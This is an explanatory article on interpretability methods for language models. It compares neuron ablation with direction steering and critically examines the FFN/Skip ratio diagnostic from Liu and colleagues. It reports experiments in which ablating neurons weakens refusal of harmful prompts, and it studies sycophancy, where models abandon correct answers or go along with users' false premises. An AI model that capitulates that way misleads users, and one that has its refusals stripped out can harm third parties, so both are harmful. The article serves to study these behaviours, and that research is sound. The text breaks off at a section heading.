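# Choosing between neuron-level and direction-based interventions for a language model behaviour

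## What are neuron-level and direction-based interventions?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. After training, there are two main ways to change its behaviour without retraining it, both of which alter some of the values it computes while it runs. A neuron-level intervention changes how much particular small units, called neurons, contribute to the computation. A direction-based intervention shifts the model's whole internal state some distance along a chosen line. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its output. Researchers use them to find out which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, and to control behaviour, for instance to get answers in Chinese instead of English.

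### From text to a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a vector of 768 numbers at each token position.

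These vectors pass through a stack of layers. That GPT-2 has 12, and Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba, has 36. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another. For example, after "The Colosseum is in", it can bring information about "Colosseum" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward layer (FFN, also called the MLP) then processes each position separately.

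Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. Writing h for the residual stream:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream at any layer as the token's first vector plus every update so far. Both kinds of intervention depend on this, because a researcher can remove one component's contribution from a sum or add a vector that no component supplied.

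After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, to turn the residual stream into a prediction. It multiplies each token's vector by the residual stream, number by number, and adds up the results (the dot product) to get that token's score, or logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. The first word of an answer often determines what kind of answer follows. For example, an answer that begins with "Sorry" is probably a refusal, while one that begins with "Sure" probably is not. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) therefore measures a behaviour by its logit gap, the average logit of one set of first tokens minus the average logit of another.

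### Neurons and directions

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It has two halves, which *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls a key and a value. The key is a stored pattern. Comparing it with the incoming vector yields a single number, the neuron's activation, which varies with the input. The value is a fixed vector, the same for every input, and researchers also call it the neuron's write direction. The layer multiplies each write direction w by the activation a of its neuron and adds up the results:

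FFN update = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Newer models use a more complicated formula for the activation, but the output is still a weighted sum of this kind. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, or 9,728 per layer.

Because logits are dot products, a neuron's direct effect on any token's logit is a × (u·w), ignoring a final rescaling step. Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its write direction and u is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this formula to label neurons from the weights alone. Geva and colleagues had earlier ranked the whole vocabulary this way for a sample of write directions in GPT-2. One direction raised the logits of "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Human annotators could connect about 37% of the top-ranked tokens with a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors, so the write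 directions carry meaning, though people can't interpret much of it. The formula covers only the direct effect, and a neuron in an early layer can matter much more through its influence on later layers.

A direction, in this field, is any vector in the space of the residual stream, considered as a line along which the state can move. It need not belong to any neuron. The usual way to find one for a given behaviour is to subtract averages, which gives a difference-of-means vector:

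v = average h on examples with the behaviour − average h on examples without it

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) gives a harmless example. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests with a slightly awkward premise, such as drafting an unkind message, and answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its reply. The vector is the average residual stream at layer 40 of 80 for the clarifying cases minus the average for the rest, scaled to length one. Jalal-Kamali computed it from half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

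Such a vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples, and the intended behaviour may be only part of that. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format among the possible unintended differences. Researchers try to limit this by matching the examples closely. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the two examples in each pair contain the same multiple-choice prompt and differ only in the answer. An early version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needed just one pair of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate.

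### What to edit, and what to do to it

An intervention involves choosing a target, which can be a set of neurons or a direction, and an operation, which can be removal or addition. The two choices are independent, though people often conflate them, and together they give four combinations. In the table, v̂ is the direction v scaled to length one, and α and k are numbers that the researcher picks.

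| Target | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Ablation: set the activation a to zero or to its average | Amplification: replace a with k × a, where k is greater than 1 |
| A direction | Ablation by projection: h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂ | Direction injection, or activation steering: h ← h + αv |

The simplest neuron ablation sets the activation to zero, which subtracts a × w from the residual stream. Liu and colleagues get the same result by zeroing the neuron's write direction in the model's weights. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes only the part specific to the current input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more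 principled.

Amplification with k = 2 doubles a neuron's contribution. In an early form of amplification, Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half by raising the weight of only 10 write directions. Doubling an activation near zero changes almost nothing, but adding a fixed amount avoids this problem. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses addition, although its "neurons" are output units of attention, not feed-forward neurons.

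Removing a direction means measuring how much of the residual stream lies along it (the dot product h·v̂) and subtracting that component. Jalal-Kamali did this at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise add the component back. Injection adds the same vector for every input. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, notes that injection takes far less compute than further training because it leaves the weights unchanged.

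Studies of neurons tend to use removal, while studies of directions tend to use addition. A comparison between the two can therefore change both the target and the operation, so if one intervention works and the other fails, it is unclear which change made the difference.

### How the two kinds overlap

Every neuron writes along a direction, so the two kinds of intervention overlap. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, treats setting a neuron's activation and injecting its write direction as one operation, because both move the residual stream along the same line. The exceptions are Google's Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models, which rescale the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream. This limits how far one neuron can move the stream, but does not limit an injected vector. Conversely, replacing the model's value along one direction amounts to replacing a single neuron's value,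 after rotating the coordinate axes so that one lies along that direction (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023).

Removal and addition also overlap. Ahmad and colleagues work with pairs of true and false statements and place every edit to a neuron on a single scale. At 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, at 0 its activation is halfway between those for the true and false statements, and at −1 it has the activation for the opposite statement. Zero ablation and mean ablation each fall at a point on this scale that varies from prompt to prompt. An ablation can therefore leave part of a signal in place, or go past 0 and partly reverse it.

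The two targets still differ in how much they cover. Suppose a toy residual stream is (2, 5, 0), and one neuron has the write direction (0, 1, 0) and an activation of 3. That neuron wrote 3 of the 5 on the second axis, and other components wrote the remaining 2.

- Ablating the neuron takes away its 3 and leaves (2, 2, 0).
- Projecting out the second axis takes away everything on it, whatever the source, and leaves (2, 0, 0).
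- Injecting 4 along the second axis gives (2, 9, 0).
- Amplifying the neuron by a factor of 2 adds another 3 and gives (2, 8, 0).

Suppose a token's vector in the unembedding matrix is (1, 1, 0). Its logit starts at 7. Ablating the neuron lowers it to 4, and projecting out the axis lowers it to 2. The injection raises it to 11, and the amplification raises it to 10. Ablation and projection give different logits only because other components also wrote to that axis.

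In real models, a neuron's write direction rarely lies along one meaningful axis, so ablating the neuron usually disturbs other things as well. Unless the edit comes at the very end, later layers also compute their own updates from the altered state and may amplify the change or partly cancel it. A very large injection swamps everything else in the residual stream, and the output becomes repetitive or meaningless.

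### Necessity and sufficiency

A neuron, a set of neurons or a direction is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues use a stricter sense of sufficiency, in which the behaviour must appear when only that component is active. Adding the component does not test this stricter sense, because the rest of the model keeps running.

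Heimersheim and Nanda use small imaginary circuits to show that sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. If a unit C switches on when either A or B is on, turning on A is enough to activate C, but C stays on without A as long as B is on. If C instead requires both A and B, removing A switches C off, but A alone cannot switch it on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers for overlooking this distinction when they find a set of components that can change a behaviour and describe it as the mechanism, even though other pathways might produce the behaviour equally well.

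In real models, sufficiency and necessity come in degrees. When Jalal-Kamali added the clarifying-question direction at the highest strength, the share of test requests that drew a clarifying question rose from 40% to 86%. The added vector was large, about as long as the residual stream at that layer, but the replies stayed fluent. Adding an equally long vector in the opposite direction lowered the share to 0%. Removing the direction cut the share from 42% to 18% on one half of the requests and from 46% to 10% on the other, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The direction is therefore largely sufficient but only partly necessary, since the model still asked some clarifying questions without it.

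### Why the choice matters

The choice between editing a neuron and editing a direction matters mainly because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Each concept must then be a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because neurons with mixed roles can arise even when there are enough dimensions for every concept. Whatever the cause, removing one such neuron may only slightly reduce the target behaviour and may damage an unrelated one.

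Some behaviours nevertheless depend on very few neurons. In the four models Ahmad and colleagues examined, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the signal behind a true-or-false verdict. Liu and colleagues found that ablating 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014% of the total, shrank the logit gap for refusal by 64%. Ablating the 50 top-ranked neurons for the choice between English and Chinese in the same model had no effect, but injecting a direction switched the answers from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts.

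A method that works well for one behaviour can fail completely for another, even within a single model. Liu and colleagues propose a quick measurement, the FFN/Skip ratio, to help researchers choose an intervention for a given behaviour without trying them all.

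## How does the main diagnostic, the FFN/Skip ratio, work?

The FFN/Skip ratio is part of perturbation probing, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in April 2026 for finding the neurons behind a behaviour. It runs a model on two versions of a prompt, scores every feed-forward neuron, and then ablates the top-scoring neurons to test whether the behaviour depends on them. The ratio comes from the same runs.

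Two of the behaviours they studied illustrate the steps: sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and the choice between answering in English and in Chinese.

### From a behaviour to a direction

The researcher first chooses two sets of tokens, R and A, that could begin the model's answer. For sycophancy, R contains "No" and A contains "Yes", and a typical prompt is "The capital of France is London, right?" For language choice, R contains five common English words and A contains five common Chinese characters. The logit gap F is the average logit of the tokens in R minus the average logit of the tokens in A. A positive gap predicts that the model will contradict the user in the sycophancy case, or answer in English in the language case.

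Since logits are dot products with the final residual stream h, the gap is one too. Let d be the average unembedding vector of the tokens in R minus the average for those in A. Then, leaving aside a constant that some models add:

F = d · h

The direction d comes from the model's weights alone and, unlike a difference-of-means vector, requires no examples of the behaviour.

### Scoring every neuron

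The next step is to alter the prompt in a way that should flip the decision and change as little else as possible. For sycophancy, the researcher pairs a wrong premise with a right one, for example by replacing London with Paris. For language choice, the pair is an English prompt and a Chinese one. The model processes each prompt once (a forward pass), and the researcher records every neuron's activation both times. A neuron with write direction w then gets two numbers:

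coupling c = d · w

signed importance I = c × (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original)

A neuron's coupling is how much one unit of its activation directly moves the gap. Its signed importance is therefore the change in its direct contribution to the gap when the prompt changes.

As an example with invented numbers and only three dimensions, suppose d = (2, −1, 0) and a neuron has the write direction (1, −1, 2). Its coupling is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If its activation is 2 on the London prompt and 0.5 on the Paris prompt, its signed importance is 3 × (0.5 − 2) = −4.5. Making the premise true therefore reduces the neuron's push towards "No" by 4.5. Another neuron has the write direction (1, 2, 5), and its activation rises from 1 to 9. Its coupling is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so its signed importance is also 0. This neuron responds strongly to the change of prompt but has no direct effect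 on the choice between "Yes" and "No".

Liu and colleagues rank the neurons by the absolute size of this score and keep the top 50. They found the coupling essential. When they ranked neurons by the change in activation alone, ablating 50 had less effect than ablating 10, because the longer list included neurons whose opposing effects partly cancelled out.

Their handling of signs is not fully consistent. The published algorithm combines a neuron's scores across prompts by taking the root mean square, which can't be negative, yet their list of the top 20 refusal neurons gives every one a negative score. They also treat a positive coupling as a push towards R, which is correct only if the activation is positive. But Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations in models with the newer type of feed-forward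 layer.

### Validation and cost

A high score only suggests that a neuron contributes to the behaviour, so three tests follow. Ablating the top neurons tests whether they are necessary. Patching copies their activations from a prompt that triggers the behaviour into one that doesn't, which tests whether they are sufficient. Restoration resets the neurons to their original activations while the model processes the altered prompt, which tests whether they account for the whole change in the gap. Liu and colleagues report all three tests for refusal in Qwen3-4B, where patching reproduced 89.5% of the gap and restoration recovered 107.7%, a slight overshoot.

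For sycophancy in the same model, ablation shrank the gap by 80%. The language neurons also had high scores, but ablating as many as 200 of them in a sister model, Qwen2.5-3B, had no effect. Because scores were high in both cases, the method needs a separate diagnostic to tell them apart.

The ranking takes two forward passes per prompt, or 32 for a set of 16 prompts. Validation takes about 150 more, including 80 to ablate five different numbers of neurons on 16 prompts each. The whole procedure takes less than ten minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip for a model with 4 billion parameters. Testing every neuron of Qwen3-4B one at a time would take at least 350,208 passes, one for each neuron.

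The saving is much smaller compared with attribution patching, the closest existing method, which estimates the effect of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass (*AtP*, 2024). The backward pass calculates how sensitive the output is to each internal value. Liu and colleagues' method skips it, which cuts memory use to about a third and makes the method usable on compressed models. But it doesn't always find better neurons. When they ablated 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, their ranking reduced the refusal gap by 61%, compared with 52% for the best gradient-based ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reductions were 30% and 43%, respectively.

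### The ratio and the rule

"Skip" refers to the skip connection, the path that carries the residual stream past each layer unchanged. Let f be the output of the last feed-forward layer, and let h_in be the residual stream entering the last layer. The printed definition is:

FFN/Skip = |d · f| / |d · h_in|

To continue the invented example, suppose h_in = (6, 2, 4) and f = (1, −2, 3). Then d · h_in = 12 − 2 = 10 and d · f = 2 + 2 = 4, so the ratio is 4/10 = 0.4. The last feed-forward layer contributes 40% as much to the gap as everything that came before it. The ratio can be calculated from one forward pass.

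Liu and colleagues propose a simple rule:

- If the ratio is above 0.3, ablate or amplify neurons.
- If it is below 0.2, inject the direction d, provided the model represents the behaviour linearly, meaning that movement along a single line is enough to switch between the alternatives.

The rule does not cover values between the two thresholds, which they chose from their results rather than from theory. In Qwen3-4B, the ratio is 0.57 for both refusal and sycophancy. It is 0.20 for language choice, which is on the boundary, not below it. They give no ratio for the other five behaviours they tested in this model.

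According to a different rule in the same paper, switching the language by injection requires a ratio between 0.3 and 1.1, because a very active last layer overwrites the injected vector and a very inactive one lets the existing signal dominate. Qwen3-4B satisfies this rule with its value of 0.57 but not with its language ratio of 0.20. The two rules are compatible if one uses the ratio for the behaviour in question and the other uses a general ratio for the model, but the paper doesn't make this distinction. It also lists Qwen2.5-7B at 1.06 in one table and 6.10 in another.

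Under the printed definition, the ratio depends on the chosen tokens, which set the direction d, and on the prompt, which affects f and h_in. Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, a summary from the security company where the three researchers work, nevertheless describes the ratio as a single number per model. Anyone applying the rule to a new behaviour should calculate the ratio for that behaviour.

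### Opposition and routing

The rule is based on how a model acquired the behaviour. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then train it on people's preferences to make it an assistant. Liu and colleagues argue that pre-training leaves a tendency to go along with whatever the prompt suggests, and that the residual stream carries this tendency from layer to layer. If later training teaches the reverse, such as contradicting a false premise, a few late feed-forward neurons carry the opposing signal. Ablating them removes the only source of opposition, so the older tendency returns. They call this arrangement an opposition circuit. Its feed-forward neurons still contribute heavily near the end of the network, so the ratio should be high.

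Language choice is different because developers had no reason to train against it later. A model learns in pre-training to answer in the language of the prompt, and attention carries information about that language to the position where the answer begins. Many feed-forward neurons respond to the language but write little along d, so ablating them has almost no effect. Liu and colleagues call this a routing circuit. The FFN/Skip ratio should be low, and adding d to the residual stream at a middle layer may override the signal from attention.

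They found some support for this account by comparing Qwen2.5-7B before and after its later training. Every weight change above their detection threshold was in attention, and none was in the 50 neurons they had identified. Yet the refusal gap had grown from about 4 to about 16. They concluded that later training had changed attention so that it sent stronger signals through existing neurons. Opposition circuits therefore also depend on attention, and differ from routing circuits mainly in having a narrow final stage that a researcher can remove.

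Earlier research on toxic language supports the idea of opposition, but not the idea that only a few neurons are responsible for it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimization, a common way of training on people's preferences. The training left the ability to produce toxic text in place and bypassed it with an offset spread over many layers. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models and concluded that dampening a few toxic neurons only partly explains the reduction in toxicity.

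Liu and colleagues argue that neuron ablation works only if later training opposes a pre-training tendency and that opposition is concentrated in feed-forward neurons. The second condition makes the explanation partly circular, because the main evidence of concentration is that ablation works. The first condition is hard to apply. For example, they describe tool use as opposing pre-training in their text but mark it as not doing so in their table.

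The evidence for the routing account is also mixed. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a language direction reliably changed the output language in several model families, while removing it did not completely erase the language. This is consistent with a widely distributed signal that can still be shifted along one direction. However, a failed ablation does not prove that neurons have no control over language. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), setting language neurons to zero in Llama-3.1-8B did not have the intended effect, but setting them to −1 did. Liu later found that adding enough of a single neuron's write direction in Qwen3-4B switches English answers to Chinese.

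### What the ratio leaves out

The formula's numerator does not match the discussion around it. The formula includes only the feed-forward output, but Liu and colleagues write that the ratio measures the last layer's total contribution, including signals that attention passes on from earlier neurons. They add that a version limited to the feed-forward part predicted the effect of ablation less well, with an R² (the share of the variation between models that a measure explains) of 0.52, against 0.81 for the ratio they used. Read literally, the printed formula is the limited version, so a researcher who follows it may get the weaker measure.

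Measuring the whole layer instead of the feed-forward part alone can reverse the advice. In the invented example, suppose attention in the last layer adds (−1, 1, 2), which contributes −3 to the gap. The feed-forward part alone gives a ratio of 4/10 = 0.4, which under the rule means editing neurons. The whole layer contributes 4 − 3 = 1, so the ratio falls to 0.1, which means using injection. Attention and the feed-forward part can also oppose each other in real models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured contributions to the logit of a target word that some prompts told the model to avoid. In the last layers, attention lowered the logit while the feed-forward part consistently raised it.

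Taking absolute values also hides which answer the layer favours. If f were (−1, 2, 3), its contribution would be −4 and the ratio would still be 0.4, but removing it would make the model more likely to say "No". This could well happen near the end of a model. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that, in every model it examined, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, were densest in the final layers. The ratio is also unstable when the incoming stream barely favours either answer, because the denominator is then close to zero.

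A more basic problem is that the ratio covers only the last layer, while the neurons it is supposed to assess are in several. Only 8 of the top 20 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B are in the last layer, and the sycophancy neurons begin at layer 20 of 36. Whatever the earlier neurons write along d is already in the residual stream by the last layer, so it counts in the denominator. The top-ranked refusal neuron, for example, is in layer 32. The more such a neuron adds to the gap, the lower the ratio, even though ablating it would have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues interpret the ratio as showing how much of the decision is still open at the last layer rather than settled earlier. That may well correlate with successful ablation, but it doesn't measure how much the neurons a researcher would ablate contribute.

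Liu later used the same name for a different ratio, the length of the vector a single neuron writes divided by the length of the residual stream. This ratio doesn't involve d, so a neuron that writes at right angles to d can score highly on it while scoring zero on the original measure. The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore don't carry over.

### Does the first token decide the behaviour?

Everything so far assumes that the behaviour is a choice between two kinds of answer, and that the first token reveals the choice. For refusal, Liu and colleagues found that the sign of the gap correctly predicted the reply to 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families. They report no similar check for sycophancy, where the first token can be misleading. In one of their examples, the reply starts by agreeing with the user but then corrects them. After 10 neurons were ablated, Qwen3.5-2B answered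 the question about London with "Yes, that is correct", and then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France.

Other researchers have found larger mismatches. *My Answer is C* (2024) concluded that first-token scores on multiple-choice questions heavily misrepresented the full answers written by models trained to follow instructions. In mathematics, the first token may have very little effect on whether a solution is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced a version of Google's Gemma 4 to start its solutions with different tokens. The model gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5%, but its accuracy was nearly the same across the 20 most likely ones. A logit gap would be a poor predictor of success on such a task.

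The choice of tokens also affects which neurons rank highest. When Liu and colleagues cut the set of compliance tokens from five to two, 78–86% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. Only 54% stayed the same when they expanded the refusal set from one token to three, and 30% when they used a completely different refusal token. They consider this appropriate because a new token defines a new direction and so a different circuit. But for someone who wants to control refusal in general, the list of neurons depends heavily on a fairly arbitrary decision. The choice of altered prompt has less influence. Three ways of changing the sycophancy prompts had 30–35 of the top 50 neurons in common.

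### Do the effects of neurons add up?

The scores also assume that neurons act independently, so that ablating two has the same effect as ablating each separately and adding the results. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the change in the gap from ablating neuron i, neuron j, and both:

violation = |change from both − change from i − change from j| / |change from both|

They argue that effects within a layer must add exactly, because every neuron calculates its activation from the same input and ablating one leaves the others unchanged. However, later layers could still react non-additively to the two ablations. A neuron can also directly affect neurons in later layers by changing their input.

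They tested all 105 pairs of the top 15 neurons in each of four models. In Qwen3-4B, the average violation was 2.2% among pairs with measurable effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 6.4% within a layer and 25.9% across layers. In Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise, so the test was uninformative.

Adding up the effects of many neurons gave similar results. In Qwen3-4B, the sum for the top 50 neurons was within 3.7% of the measured effect of ablating them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effect was 11% larger than predicted for 50 neurons and 37% larger for 1,000. The assumption therefore holds well for refusal in Qwen3-4B and less well elsewhere.

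For sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, ablating one neuron flipped 1 of 16 answers, ablating another flipped 2, and ablating both flipped 5. Liu and colleagues call the circuit cooperative, but the two neurons' effects on the gap could still have been additive. An answer flips only when its gap crosses zero, so two reductions that are each too small to flip an answer can do so together.

Oskin found a much larger departure in a model the size of GPT-2. Removing the components that contributed most to a token lowered its logit by only 42–50% of their summed contributions, because changes in the remaining components' output offset the rest. Errors of this kind may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) examined gradient-based linear scores in GPT-2 and traced 80% of the error to four components, which is a good reason to test the highest-ranked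 neurons directly.

A further weakness is that signed importance counts only what a neuron writes along d itself. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the same problem for attention. Later attention can reverse the sign of a contribution, and a later feed-forward layer can make a seemingly irrelevant contribution relevant. A neuron that works through later layers in this way gets a score near zero, however strongly it controls the behaviour. Liu found several such neurons. His later search ranks candidates by the change in activation alone, then tests them by intervention.

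### The correction for Gemma

The coupling c = d · w also assumes that a neuron's output reaches the residual stream unchanged. This assumption fails in the Gemma models that rescale the feed-forward output, because the effect of one neuron then depends on what the rest of the layer produces. Liu and colleagues got false positives in the early layers of these models when they used the ordinary coupling. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) describes the same complication for attention in Gemma 2.

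Their correction replaces c with a measured slope. The researcher raises a neuron's activation a by a small amount ε, lowers it by the same amount, and records the gap each time:

corrected coupling = [F(a + ε) − F(a − ε)] / 2ε

Because the model recalculates everything after the neuron, the slope includes the rescaling and any indirect effects through later layers. Using the slope removed the false positives. However, measuring it directly takes two forward passes per neuron, so it is practical only for a shortlist. The slope also describes only small changes around the current activation, whereas ablation removes the activation completely.

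## How well does the ratio predict when removing neurons works?

Liu and colleagues tested their rule by ablating the top-ranked neurons for eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, and by comparing the ratio with the effect of ablation across 13 models from four families. They measured success by the gap drop, the percentage by which ablation shrinks the logit gap.

### Eight behaviours in one model

Removing neurons worked for two of the eight behaviours, shrinking the gap by 64% for refusal and 80% for sycophancy. It had no effect on the other six, although all six had neurons with high scores. Those six were choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, starting to reason step by step, recognising a maths problem, calling a tool and writing code.

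Stronger edits had little or no effect where the original ones had failed. Ablating 200 neurons for factual recall removed at most 1 of 16 correct answers, and amplifying the maths neurons changed nothing. But these null results may not hold for other models or operations. In SmolLM3-3B, ablating the code neurons made the model write more code, apparently because those neurons had been suppressing it. And in Qwen3-4B itself, Liu later found a single-neuron language switch that worked on all 12 test prompts.

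These results are consistent with the rule but are a weak test of it. Most of the failures are among the five behaviours with no published ratio, so the only comparison left is between refusal and sycophancy, which share a high ratio, and language, which has a low one.

The 80% figure for sycophancy is also uncertain. In the comparison of eight behaviours, it is the effect of ablating 50 neurons, but in a later comparison of nine models, the same figure for the same model is the effect of ablating 200. If 200 is correct, sycophancy did not respond much more strongly than refusal, where ablating 200 neurons shrank the gap by 71%.

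### Random neurons and new prompts

The refusal experiment has the best controls. Liu and colleagues used 16 harmful prompts to find the neurons. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by only 0.2%, and ablating 50 from early layers changed it by 0.7%. The 64% drop therefore depends on which 50 neurons are ablated.

The effect also held on new prompts. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, ablating the 50 neurons shrank the gap by 57%, while the random control again changed it by 0.2%. Ablating only the top 10 neurons, however, shrank the gap by 1.8% on HarmBench but by 56% in a separate experiment on the same model. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the evidence that the 50 neurons matter is stronger than the evidence for any claim about the top 10.

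When they split the prompts randomly in half, the two halves produced lists with 47 of 50 neurons in common. This shows that the ranking is reproducible, but not that it is right. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) audited several ways of ranking a model's components and found that ranking by average activation was almost perfectly stable but very poor at identifying which components mattered. The ablations are much better evidence than the overlap that the ranking picks out the neurons that matter.

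Even with a large gap drop, ablation mostly changed the wording of the model's replies to 520 harmful prompts, and only 3 replies complied with the request. For refusal, the gap drop therefore mainly measures control over how the model phrases its answer.

### Sycophancy: one set of neurons, two opposite effects

The sycophancy experiments show that the choice of operation matters as much as the choice of neurons. Most of these experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model in the main experiments, which has about 147,000 feed-forward neurons. Its ratio is 0.34, just high enough to meet the rule's threshold for editing neurons.

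In one test, after the model answered a factual question correctly, the user asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The unaltered model accepted the wrong answer on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%), sometimes apologising for its correct one. After Liu and colleagues ablated 20 neurons, it accepted none. For example, it kept its answer that humans have 46 chromosomes when the user suggested 48. All 11 changes were improvements, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but with only 30 questions the true rate after ablation could still be as high as 10%. The test had no random-neuron control. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 50 neurons reduced the rate from 60% to 16.7%.

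Ablation was harmful in another test, where the false claim was in the user's first message, as in the question about London being the capital of France. On 200 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the unaltered model corrected the user about 52% of the time. Ablating 10 neurons reduced the correction rate to zero, while doubling the contribution of the same neurons raised it to 88%.

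Liu and colleagues suggest that these neurons make the model second-guess what has just been said, which leads it to correct a user's false premises but also to back down from its own correct answers. Ablating the neurons therefore removes a useful behaviour along with a harmful one. A researcher can't predict this from the FFN/Skip ratio, because the rule covers when to edit neurons but not whether to ablate or amplify them.

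If this explanation is right, amplification should also make the model give in more often when a user challenges it. The researchers did not report that test, so the improvement from 52% to 88% may have a hidden cost. The gain was also smaller in Qwen3-4B, and it shrank as the prompts became less like those used to find the neurons:

- On the 16 original prompts, correction rose from 56% to 88%.
- On 50 new prompts of a similar kind, it rose from 44% to 72%.
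- On the 200 TruthfulQA prompts, it rose from 49% to 63%.

Multiplying the neurons' contribution by five instead of two made the output less coherent.

### How reliable are the sycophancy scores?

Some of the sycophancy results are inconsistent. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-2B, the model corrected 14 of 16 false premises before any ablation, 9 with two neurons ablated and 4 with five ablated. Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment five times, each time with 8 prompts drawn at random from the same 16, and found no corrections with five neurons ablated. If the model still corrected 4 of the 16, the chance that all five samples missed those 4 is less than one in ten million. The scoring or the setup must have differed between the runs.

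Scoring is difficult because a reply can contradict itself, as the ablated model's answer about London did. By the seventh token of that reply, the logit gap favoured "No" more strongly than at the start of the unaltered model's reply. A score based on the opening words would count the reply as sycophantic, even though the user gets the right information.

Errors are also common when a user challenges a correct answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that searching replies for matching text underestimated capitulation by 18 percentage points in a Qwen model and 24 in a Llama model, because models often mention the correct answer while abandoning it. Overestimates can be even larger. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), between 50% and 99% of apparent capitulations were deflections, and the problem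 was worse when the challenge did not explicitly ask the model to reconsider. A fall from 11 to 0 out of 30 is large, but with a sample this small, each reply needs careful grading.

### Does stopping capitulation also stop self-correction?

The 30-question test included only questions the model had answered correctly at first, so it could not show whether the ablated model would still change a wrong answer when challenged.

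*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this with a direction instead of neurons. Lee gave models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong, without offering a reason or an alternative. Qwen3-4B abandoned 6.1% of its right answers when challenged, and injecting a direction at a middle layer reduced this to 0%. But the, injection also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change. In the TruthfulQA test, the model has to correct the user's mistake rather than its own, but the trade-off is similar.

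The cost could be greater when the model has room to think. In the steering experiment, Lee read the final answer without letting the model reason first. In a separate experiment without steering, Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before giving its final answer. It then repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Since 66% of its first answers were right, the challenge improved its accuracy:

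change in accuracy = 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 ≈ 5.7 percentage points

An edit that stopped the model from ever changing its answer would lose this gain. A more selective edit may be possible, because Lee found that the internal signals for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones overlapped when replies were cut short but not when they were long. However, Lee did not test steering on Qwen3-4B with long replies. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that some methods could reduce unjustified answer changes while preserving justified ones, but the benefit was modest and depended on the model.

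### The fit across 13 models

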